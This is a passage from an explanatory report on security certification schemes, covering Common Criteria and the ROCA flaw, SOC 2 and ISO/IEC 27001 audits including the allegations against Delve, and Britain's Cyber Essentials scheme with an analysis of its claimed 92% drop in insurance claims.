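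The security target defines what the laboratory examines, and the level describes how closely it does so. A vendor can therefore earn a high level for a narrow claim by leaving risky parts out of the evaluation or by assuming that certain attacks will not happen. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers could not connect a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. The paper also cites an analysis of a version of Windows that was certified at level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and had no hostile intentions.

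A protection profile limits this freedom by setting standard requirements for one type of product, such as network devices or passport chips. NIAP has abandoned assurance levels and requires products to match a profile exactly, which makes certificates within a category easier to compare.

These profile-based evaluations involve a fairly modest search for vulnerabilities. According to Patel, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws that might affect the product and tests whether they do. The evaluator assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. A buyer who hears that a product has passed "penetration testing" may imagine a much tougher test.

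### Cost, demand and uptake

Patel and Janovsky et al. both report that an evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is hard to justify for a cheap webcam, and governments later introduced simpler labels for consumer devices.

Vendors pay for certification mainly because governments require it. US policy makes certification against NIAP's profiles a condition of selling security products for national security systems. For those sales the mark is no longer voluntary, and its market reward is access to government buyers.

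jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, compiled by a testing laboratory, counted 382 certified products in 2024, down from a record 470 in 2023. About half had a level of 4 or higher, 13% had a lower one, and 39% had met a protection profile without receiving a level. France certified 74 products, the United States 73 and the Netherlands 69. Printers and copiers made up the largest group in Asia and Australia, network devices in North America, and security chips in Europe.

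By August 2026 the research project sec-certs had recorded 6,788 certificates, including expired ones. Smart cards and related chips made up about a third of certificates in its breakdown by product type. Overall uptake is unknown because nobody has a reliable count of eligible products, but a few hundred certificates a year can cover only a tiny part of the software and hardware on sale. Uptake is probably much higher among security chips, since four large makers of these chips, NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics and Infineon, received the most certificates in 2024.

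### What published vulnerabilities show

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in Czechia provides the best data on how products fare after certification. Its software read the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and compared product names and versions with entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89% were correct.

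Researchers found at least one published vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%). These figures are probably too low, because their software could match only 13% of all certificates to a product in the vulnerability database. The most common faults, such as failing to check input properly, were much the same as in open-source software.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. Some of these flaws may have been outside the evaluated boundary, or the vendor may already have patched them. The analysis software could not identify these cases, so the figure does not prove that the laboratories failed.

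The project also tested whether stricter evaluations went with better security. The assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1). Products at higher levels did tend to have less serious flaws, with a moderate correlation between assurance level and average severity (−0.28). The correlation with severity was slightly stronger for the thoroughness of the vulnerability analysis (−0.34).

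These results offer some support for the levels, but product type may partly explain them. For example, two of the level 7 products on the Common Criteria portal are data diodes, simple devices that let data flow in only one direction. An operating system has far more code in which to find serious flaws. The analysis also left out smart cards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database.

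### The ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips

The best-known failure of a certified product involved smart cards. Many cards and computers use RSA, an encryption method whose private key depends on two large prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from that product.

In January 2017 researchers found that chips from the German company Infineon generated primes with a recognisable structure. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, showed that an attacker could use this structure to calculate a private key from the public key alone. The flaw had been present since at least 2012, and some of the affected chips were certified at EAL5+, a level 5 evaluation with extra requirements.

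A presentation by Ansper (2017) describes the attack on a 2048-bit key, a common size at the time. The attacker tries about 2^34 (17 billion) possible values for one hidden number. For each value, the attacker searches for another hidden number, which takes about a fifth of a second. The whole search would take one processor core more than a century, but thousands of cores can share the work. Nemec and colleagues estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key and $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher.

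The faulty function was within the certified scope. Finding primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. Infineon states in its *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that BSI certified this function as part of a software library, and that the certification found no mathematical weakness. The chip's random number generator worked properly, so testing it would not have exposed the problem.

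The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange wrote on cr.yp.to (2017) that the method had apparently never had a public review. They also quoted the discoverers' complaint that certification rewards secrecy. A design earns extra credit if it would be hard for attackers to obtain, which discourages vendors from showing it to outside experts.

The researchers who found the flaw never saw the design. They collected large numbers of keys from cards and noticed statistical patterns, which a laboratory could also have done. Infineon describes the mathematics behind the attack as newly developed, so evaluators years earlier may have had no standard test for the weakness. Even so, a laboratory and a government agency had both approved the function at a level meant to resist highly skilled attackers.

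Certification also made the flaw spread further, because card makers build on certified chips and refer to the chip's certificate in their own. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 5,394 certificates, identified about a dozen components that at least 10% of all certified products relied on.

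Tracing the affected products was slow. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017, but Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, learned of the problem only in early September. The country was about to hold local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

### Paperwork and smart cards

Critics have long called Common Criteria slow, expensive and too focused on documents. Patel's account supports much of this criticism. Vendors often hire consultants to write the required documents, which then go back and forth between vendor and laboratory until they pass. The instructions for setting up a product as evaluated are often in a separate supplement, and some administrators run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists.

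The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory. A national body checks the laboratory's work, a safeguard that TRUSTe's seal lacked, but this check may not catch an attack that the evaluator never considered. Patel recounts how researchers defeated a certified card-payment terminal by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to an internal wire.

Smart cards are the usual counterexample. They are small, have a limited purpose and change less often than most software, so a long evaluation can remain relevant for years. Many also go through evaluations at level 5 or 6. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct published flaws in certified smart cards, affecting 23 certificates, but the industry's reporting habits make that number unreliable.

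Attackers' experience is more informative. Researchers who extracted a secret from Google's Titan security key in 2021 wrote that a direct attack on a commercial security chip is usually very hard. They practised on a smart card that used similar technology and gave them more control. This suggests that the chips' defences work, although vendors might have built them even without certification.

Other certified products had security flaws. One card had the Minerva flaw, which leaked information through the time that calculations took. Its maker had built it on a certified library that offered both secure functions and faster, unprotected ones. The library's documents described the difference, but the card apparently used the fast functions and was still certified. Earlier, researchers had recovered keys from Taiwanese identity cards with a faulty random number generator. *Factoring RSA keys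 from certified smart cards* (cr.yp.to) reports that the cards' chip had a level 4 certificate.

The record suggests that smart-card evaluation is demanding, but it does not show that certification at a high assurance level rules out serious flaws. No systematic comparison with uncertified chips appears to exist, so it is hard to say how much of certified chips' security comes from the evaluations.

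### When the product changes

A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep a version with a known flaw. Patel considers this a defect of the whole approach.

Vendors can extend a certificate to a slightly changed product without a full new evaluation, through a process called assurance continuity. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 of these updates for products in which vulnerabilities had appeared. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the original certificate. In several, flaws were dismissed as outside the part of the product that was evaluated, with the reasoning in a confidential report.

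Since June 2019 the international portal has moved certificates to an archive after five years unless the vendor extends them. American certificates from 2026 run for two years, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria* list. Early withdrawals seem to have little to do with security. Janovsky and colleagues found published vulnerabilities for only two of the 43 certificates that lasted less than a year.

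Even two years is a long time for software that changes every week. A cloud service may have no fixed version to evaluate and no configuration for the customer to reproduce. Patel suggests certifying either the process that produces each release or only a small, stable core of the software, but says neither idea is ready for use.

Machine learning poses a further problem because a trained model has no list of behaviours that a laboratory can test one by one, as it can with encryption options. The model's behaviour may change whenever the developer retrains it, and its typical failures are found through experiment. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for such a component should state.

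### The European successor

The European Union is replacing its members' national schemes with a common one, EUCC, which keeps the Common Criteria method. Regulation 2024/482 sets out the rules and builds on an earlier recognition agreement between European countries. EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly the laboratory searches for vulnerabilities. Steps 1 and 2 on Common Criteria's five-step scale for that search count as "substantial", and steps 3 to 5 count as "high".

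EUCC opened on 27 February 2025. France issued the first two certificates six weeks later, according to *Introducing EUCC*, a page by Thales, which received one of them. By late August 2026, the *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* list maintained by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had 74 certificates. EU countries certified about 220 products under their national schemes in 2024, according to jtsec's figures. Those schemes ran alongside EUCC during a transition period, so the early EUCC total probably understates demand.

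The count also overstates the variety of products. Over two days in May 2026, France issued ten EUCC certificates for different configurations of one family of identity-card software. Of 24 entries on ENISA's list, 20 were for smart cards, security chips or their software. So far, EUCC has mainly attracted the companies that already used Common Criteria.

Its future may depend on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets compulsory security requirements for most connected products. According to the programme of the September 2026 ICCC, the industry's annual conference, manufacturers were increasingly prioritising this law. ENISA has proposed a way for EUCC certification to cover the law's requirements, which would give even vendors that do not sell to governments a legal reason to seek a certificate.

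## Security audits that business customers demand, 2010 to 2026

Common Criteria works best for products with a fixed version, which many cloud services lack. Companies that buy these services usually ask instead for evidence about the supplier's security controls, the measures it takes to protect data, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. Suppliers mostly provide a SOC 2 report, the usual choice in the United States, or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which is more common elsewhere. Both are legally voluntary.

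### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC reports in 2011. They cover companies that handle other companies' data, such as payroll processors and cloud providers. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026), published in the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, explains the system. SOC 1 reports cover controls that could affect a customer's financial accounts. SOC 2 reports can cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data correctly), confidentiality and privacy.

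The AICPA writes the criteria, and only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can sign the report. The criteria set general aims, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them. To keep strangers out of a system, for example, one company might give staff hardware keys while another relies on passwords and a code sent by phone. The auditor tests the controls the company has listed and gives an opinion on them.

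A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the auditor might check that the company has a sound procedure for closing leavers' accounts. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor would also check when the company closed the accounts of a sample of people who left in those months.

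The buyer receives a long document that opens with the auditor's opinion and a signed statement from the company's management, followed by a description of the system. A Type II report then lists each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. A company can receive a favourable opinion even if some controls fail, so a buyer who reads only the first pages may miss important problems. There is no pass mark, and the Journal of Accountancy points out that the word "compliance" never appears in SOC 2 examinations, although vendors often promise it. The reports are confidential, but companies share them with customers and others who know enough about the service to understand them.

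### How ISO/IEC 27001 differs

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, a management-system standard for information security. It requires an organisation to assess its risks, decide how to deal with them and keep reviewing the results. The 2022 version lists 93 possible controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

A certification body, usually an accredited one, audits the organisation and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. The buyer typically sees a page or two naming the organisation and the certificate's scope. This is easier to check than a SOC 2 report but contains no test results. The scope may also cover only one office or service, and the buyer may use a different one.

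### How a voluntary report became a near-requirement

Large companies send new suppliers long security questionnaires, many of which ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Either document spares both sides repeated inspections. Once enough buyers ask for one, a supplier without it has to explain why in every negotiation.

According to the Journal of Accountancy, SOC reporting was once a niche and is now one of the most popular examinations of its type, and many companies seek a SOC 2 report because a contract requires it. *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026), a brochure from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, adds that customers send extra questionnaires when a report is late. In June 2026 the compliance company Scytale advertised on billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week. Its message was that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC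 2 and the reader didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*).

All these sources earn money from audits or represent people who do, so they have reason to exaggerate the demand. But they agree that the reward for getting an audit is staying eligible for contracts. A supplier can get that reward even if the buyer never judges how good the audit was.

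Figures on uptake are much weaker. ISO's annual survey counted about 71,500 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide at the end of 2022. The survey relies on certifiers to report their numbers, so the total can change when a large certifier does not take part. Any organisation can apply for a certificate, so certificate holders are a tiny share of those eligible. Uptake is presumably far higher among companies that sell software to large businesses, but nobody has a firm count of those companies. SOC 2 reports are harder to count because they are confidential. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some networks of software vendors and auditors allude to thousands of reports a year in their marketing.

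### Whether audited companies have fewer breaches

Buyers care most about whether an audit predicts fewer data breaches. Simply comparing companies with and without a report cannot show whether the audit itself reduces breaches, because the two groups differ in other ways. A company with good security can pass an audit cheaply, as in Spence's model, so audited companies might have fewer breaches even if the audit changed nothing.

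Other differences have the opposite effect. Suppliers to large businesses hold more valuable data, attract more attackers and are more likely to notice and report a breach. Listokin's study of TRUSTe had the same problem.

Comparing the same company before and after its first audit is not much better, because companies often seek a report just as they start selling to bigger customers, when they are also hiring security staff and becoming more attractive to criminals. More convincing evidence would come from similar companies whose customers started demanding reports at different times for reasons unrelated to the suppliers' security. Researchers would also need a record of breaches that didn't depend on what each company chose to disclose.

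### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous critic alleged that hundreds of SOC 2 reports were issued after little or no real auditing. The accusation concerned Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that sold software for preparing for audits and promised results in days. Delve had been through the start-up programme Y Combinator and had raised $32 million in July 2025.

Delve has confirmed one part of the story, that a spreadsheet with links to clients' draft audit reports was found in late December 2025 to be open to the public. The company's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that this was a human error and that their audit reports were still valid.

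Much of the rest comes from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an article by a writer who worked for one of Delve's clients and compared notes with others. The leak contained 575 documents, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched the reports for typical sentences and found one about software that scans devices in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical one about security policies in 492. According to DeepDelver, clients supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and everything else came from Delve's template.

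The 259 Type II reports raised a more serious question because they also contained identical test results. Every report stated that the auditor could not test the company's response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. Every report also stated that the company had made no significant changes to key staff roles and had lost no customers.

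These results are very unlikely to be true. If each company independently had a 99% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. With a 95% chance for each, it would be about one in 600,000.

DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied invented board minutes and marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had undergone neither. Some drafts reportedly contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described the system to be audited.

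The leaked files are limited evidence. The search shows that the reports shared particular sentences, but shared wording is normal when companies use similar controls. Kaushik described the files as drafts, so an auditor could in principle have corrected the results before signing. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether that happened.

A second set of data comes from the "trust pages" that Delve hosted, where customers could see the security measures its clients listed. The accountant Blake Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that DeepDelver examined 322 of these pages and reported identical SOC 2 controls on 321. Oliver had not verified the allegations. The pages are better evidence than the drafts of what clients told the public, but they do not show what any auditor tested.

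### Delve's denial and the auditors' role

Delve rejected the allegations. In a response on 20 March, it said that it provided software and did not conduct audits or issue reports, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance. Delve said its documents were standard templates for customers to adapt. It also said that customers could choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network were widely used, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

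In a video on 3 April, Kaushik and his co-founder, Selin Kocalar, called the reports a "coordinated smear campaign" and a cyberattack by someone who was not a whistleblower, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve offered its customers free repeat audits.

Delve's main defence is that independent audit firms alone were responsible for the opinions. If so, those firms had to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions for each client. DeepDelver alleged that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months had gone through two audit firms, which approved reports without real checks. Delve disputed that it had steered customers to those firms. Even if Delve is right about its own role, that would not explain why hundreds of separate examinations had the same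 results in draft.

Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme in early April. Captain Compliance quotes Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, as saying that trust between founders had broken down. The request is poor evidence about the audits, because DeepDelver had just separately accused Delve of copying software from another Y Combinator company.

### LiteLLM gets new audits

LiteLLM, one of Delve's best-known customers, makes open-source software that connects developers' programs to AI models. It had obtained two security certifications through Delve. In late March, attackers put malware that steals passwords and other credentials into LiteLLM's open-source version. On 30 March the company announced it was leaving Delve, according to AIChief's *AI Gateway LiteLLM Cuts Ties with Controversial Delve*.

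LiteLLM turned to Vanta, a competitor of Delve. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, which does not mention Delve, LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, wrote that the company would seek recertification for SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 and was looking for independent auditors.

The malware does not show that LiteLLM's earlier audits were false, although the timing made the two events look connected. A genuine Type II report covers selected controls over a past period, so a company with one can still suffer an attack. Doubts about the auditor nevertheless led LiteLLM to repeat the work, although nobody had established that its own reports were wrong.

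### How a weak report can pass

Accountants had described the conditions for such a case before DeepDelver published anything. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy reported that dozens of software vendors were selling help with SOC 2, some promising results in weeks or even hours. Their tools can save work by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems. But most vendors are not CPA firms, so they send clients to auditors who can sign the report. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some of these reports that any five were "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the cheaper auditors and so has a motive to criticise them, but anyone with several reports from the same auditor could check his claim.

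These vendors make the issuer-pays problem worse. An auditor that gets most of its work from one software vendor risks losing all of those referrals, not just one client's fees, if it slows the vendor's sales. *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 guide to professional ethics in the Journal of Accountancy, warns about this dependence. It also describes packages in which the vendor sets the audit fee, and contracts that impose a deadline or require the auditor to pay the vendor for access to evidence.

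A very low price can also be a warning. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 but paid $6,000 for a package that also included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. The company bought the package because it wanted to finish quickly and saw that well-known start-ups were Delve customers. According to DeepDelver, Delve ran an automated scan and the penetration test never took place.

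Such a purchase can pay off because quite a few large customers ticked a box without ever opening the company's report, according to DeepDelver. DeepDelver also wrote that others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and that the company lost several deals because it could not answer them honestly. This is one anonymous account, and its author admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies. But it is consistent with the incentives of employees who approve suppliers. They need a report on file, and their employer may not reward the time it takes to read a hundred pages of test results.

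Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to find bad reports. The sec-certs project could compare thousands of Common Criteria certificates only because the documents are public. A SOC 2 customer usually sees one report per supplier and has no reason to suspect that hundreds of others contain the same sentences. Outsiders could compare Delve's reports only after a leak.

### Professional and legal responses by late 2026

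Responsibility for policing SOC 2 is divided. State boards license accountants, the AICPA sets professional standards for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission becomes involved when public companies are affected. Oliver argues that this leaves it unclear who checks the reports that private companies use to win contracts.

The AICPA responded first with guidance. Its April ethics article told auditors to set their own fees and to decline or stop work if a vendor's terms prevented a proper examination. Promising customers a "100% pass rate" may break the AICPA's advertising rules, even if the vendor makes the promise.

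The AICPA then changed how accountants inspect one another's work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. In a peer review, outside accountants examine a sample of a firm's past engagements. In May 2026, the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file was often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, and compare the reports. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for outside reviews.

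From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. The article does not name Delve, but DeepDelver had also compared reports side by side, using the leaked files. This comparison should catch copied audits more easily than the old approach, because a template can look reasonable on its own. It is still a weaker test than the repeat measurements in Gujarat, because peer reviewers check the auditor's files and do not retest the client's systems.

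Customers' losses reached the courts after Mercor, an AI recruitment platform, suffered a large data breach linked to LiteLLM. ComplianceHub lists a federal lawsuit, White and Beltran v. Mercor, that also names as defendants Delve and Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM. The law firm Hausfeld reports in *Mercor Data Breach* that it filed a class action over the breach in northern California on 21 April. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports that a suit filed there on that date names Delve and alleges "sham security audits". These complaints contain only allegations, but they raise the question of whether people who never saw a security report can claim damages from a company that helped to produce it.

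In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would remove overlapping criteria and make reports easier to read. It would also direct auditors' attention to AI risks, including manipulated prompts and corrupted training data, which ISO covers in a separate management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. In November the AICPA also proposed updates to the criteria for how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Clearer reports would help customers, but companies would still choose and pay their own auditors.

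## Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, 2014 to 2026

Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in June 2014, sets the same five security controls for every applicant, whereas a company preparing for a SOC 2 audit chooses its own. CESG, the information-security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, drew the five from its investigations into attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, an official at CESG's successor, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the attackers were capable but had used ordinary techniques, and that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them from getting further.

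### Five controls and two levels

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, describes the scheme's five controls. Firewalls must allow internet access only to the services that need it. Secure configuration means setting up computers and network devices with few weaknesses and no unnecessary functions. User access control limits accounts to authorised people and gives each person only the access their job requires. Malware protection stops known malicious software and untrusted programs from running. Security update management means installing fixes for known flaws once they are available. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, told the evaluators that it now installs security patches within 14 days.

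The government regularly revises the detailed requirements. According to the guide *Cyber security for business*, the April 2026 version kept the five controls but tightened the rules on cloud services and on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

For the basic certificate, an applicant fills in an online questionnaire, gets approval from its board and sends in supporting documents. An assessor reviews the answers but doesn't test the applicant's systems. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls and adds independent testing of a sample of the systems. Both certificates last a year.

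The IT manager of Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, said the company already met about 90% of the requirements when it did the self-assessment. The outside assessor for Cyber Essentials Plus then found things that "weren't quite right", which the company fixed.

The company IASME has run the scheme for the government since 2020 and licenses several hundred certification bodies to assess applicants. These bodies often advise the applicants too. Ten of the 33 certificate users whom Pye Tait interviewed said their certification body regularly gave useful guidance, and Cafcass went through a mock assessment first. Such advice helps small firms fix problems, but assessors may then be judging work they advised on.

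It is hard to tell how strict the assessors are, because the government's *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024) counts the certificates awarded but not the applicants who fail. A certificate can also cover just part of an organisation. Since April 2026 applicants have had to describe the parts they leave out, but IASME's *Important Update* says this information will not be public.

### Why organisations apply

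Soon after the launch, the government made the certificate compulsory for some of its suppliers, mainly those that handle personal information or provide certain IT services. In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of users gave a contractual requirement as their main reason for first getting certified, and another 17% said a customer had required it. Only 16% mainly wanted to improve their security.

Application forms provide more recent data. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of official data by a company that sells certification services, found that a third party had required 29% of the basic certificates issued in the four quarters to June 2026. Commercial contracts accounted for 5,736 of these and government contracts for 5,291, so private buyers now create at least as much direct demand as the state. The most common reason for applying, at 40%, was to give customers confidence.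 Some of these applicants may have been responding to customer pressure that was not written into a contract.

Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reported that no organisation had applied in the past year because a customer asked. CyberSmart points out that the answer "required by a customer" fell to zero during 2024, as did one about data protection, probably because the form stopped offering those answers.

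The government wants large buyers to spread the scheme through their supply chains. Six banks, including Barclays and Lloyds, promised in October 2024 to include it in their supplier requirements. In *One year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asks all its industry partners to get an entry-level defence certificate, which includes Cyber Essentials, by 31 December 2026. More than 230 businesses have also signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to requiring the certificate from suppliers where the risk justifies it.

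A certified organisation based in Britain with a turnover below £20 million can also opt in to £25,000 of free insurance if its certificate applies to the whole organisation. CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover* names AIG as the insurer. In Pye Tait's survey, 55% of users had taken the cover, but almost none gave it as their main reason for getting certified. Some said £25,000 would not go far after a serious attack. Insurance Times' *UK government scheme Cyber Essentials insurance is 'appalling' for SMEs* (2023) reports that some in the insurance industry worried the scheme could make small firms think they were completely protected.

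### Uptake by size of business

In the year to March 2025, certification bodies issued 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates, according to the NCSC brochure *Cyber Essentials*. In the year to June 2026, they issued 46,245 and 15,185. Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, so even 46,245 basic certificates would cover only 0.8% of them.

Most of those businesses have no employees, and many may have little to certify. CyberSmart therefore compared the number of certificates with the 1.4 million private businesses that have employees.

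| Employees | Businesses | Basic certificates, year to June 2026 | Certificates as a share of businesses | Plus certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 8,335 | 4,302 | 51.6% | 2,150 |
| 50 to 249 | 38,435 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 3,679 |
| 10 to 49 | 220,085 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 4,801 |
| Under 10 | 1,150,875 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 4,555 |
| All | 1,417,730 | 46,245 | 3.3% | 15,185 |

These percentages are estimates because they are based on counts of certificates rather than organisations. The government's headline total of 61,430 certificates adds the two levels together, although every holder of Plus must also have a basic certificate. A large organisation may hold several certificates for different networks. Since April 2026, a group of companies certified together can also buy a separate certificate for each legal entity, which could raise the count without any new organisation joining.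 The certificate counts include public bodies and charities, while the business counts do not. The 52% for large employers is therefore probably too high.

Most organisations that join the scheme renew their certificates. From April to June 2026, renewals made up 73% of basic certificates and equalled about 85% of the certificates issued in the same quarter a year earlier. The 85% rate was the lowest in two years of figures, and the highest was 90%.

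### The 2024 impact evaluation

In late 2023, Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It also interviewed 33 of the current and former holders and wrote three case studies.

The users were not a random sample. IASME and the certification bodies sent the survey link to an unknown number of organisations. Pye Tait recruited most of the comparison group by telephone, and 6% of those it contacted that way took part. It weighted this group to resemble the users in size and location but could not match the two groups in other ways. It also chose not to measure attacks, because they are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them.

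The evaluation therefore mainly measures opinions. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. But organisations that had never been certified reported similar levels of understanding and confidence. Pye Tait thought these organisations were probably overconfident. That may be right, but users could be overconfident too, so their answers are weak evidence that they are safer.

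The evaluation reports that 69% of users thought certification had made them more competitive, but only 8% said it had done so a great deal. Another 35% said to some extent and 26% to a limited extent, while 24% saw no benefit. Buyers' answers suggest a modest reward, since 61% of users said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, but only 23% of organisations that had never held a certificate said the same.

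When users were asked whether the scheme had reduced attacks through their suppliers, 8% of those who answered had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

The government's main evidence that the scheme works comes from insurance claims. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister Feryal Clark said that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance. She said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improved security.

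Anne W traces the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. She describes the comparison group only as organisations without the certificate, and does not give the number of policies or claims. According to Pye Tait, an earlier figure of 80%, based on claims in 2022, compared certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate.

The government can't check the 92% figure against its own records. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) cited the figure as the reason for confidence in the controls, but said the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year. In another answer, reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament, the government said it did not know how many payouts the bundled insurance had made, because the policy was a commercial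 arrangement between IASME and certificate holders.

A large gap in claims could appear even if the certificate had no effect, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose that 0.4% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful, their overall claim rate is:

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.86%

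If only 30% of uncertified firms are careful, their rate is:

0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.62%

Certified firms would then make 76% fewer claims, even though certification prevents none in this example. For self-selection alone to produce the 92% gap, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That is a big difference, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

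The evaluation shows signs of self-selection. When Pye Tait asked users how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, the average scores ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Users may have overstated this, but 26% of them also used ISO/IEC 27001, compared with 11% of organisations that had never held a Cyber Essentials certificate. However, firms that get certified because a contract requires it have not necessarily chosen to be careful.

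How firms get their insurance could widen the gap further. Certified firms get this cover free, while the others presumably paid for it, and firms that pay for cover may expect to need it more. A certified firm might also be attacked but not claim on the free policy, because it forgot it had the policy or claimed on a larger one it already held.

Whatever caused a gap this large, the certificate would help insurers identify customers who rarely claim. Yet insurers required only about 2% of the basic certificates issued in the year to June 2026. They may reward certification in other ways, such as easier access to cover. The broker for Kirbys, a small law firm in the evaluation's case studies, said the certificate showed insurers that the firm took the risk seriously. But if the 92% gap held across the market, insurers would probably ask for the certificate much more often.

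### A study that could separate the explanations

Pye Tait considered following the same firms before and after certification but chose a quicker comparison survey. Researchers using a before-and-after study could wrongly attribute other improvements made at the same time to the certificate, a problem that also applies to SOC 2 audits.

Offering free certification to randomly chosen firms would solve this problem. Researchers would compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, including firms that ignored it. Careful firms would be equally common in both groups. The effect on firms that got certified because of the offer is:

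(claim rate without offer − claim rate with offer) / (share certified with offer − share certified without offer)

Suppose that 30% of firms with the offer and 5% of the others get certified, and that their annual claim rates are 2% and 2.5%. The offer then raises certification by 25 percentage points and lowers claims by 0.5 points. For firms that get certified because of the offer, certification therefore reduces the annual chance of a claim by 0.5 / 0.25, or 2 percentage points. Every firm would need the same insurance policy, so that the two groups had the same reasons to claim. Because claims are rare, researchers would need roughly 14,000 firms in each group for a good chance of detecting the 0.5-point difference.

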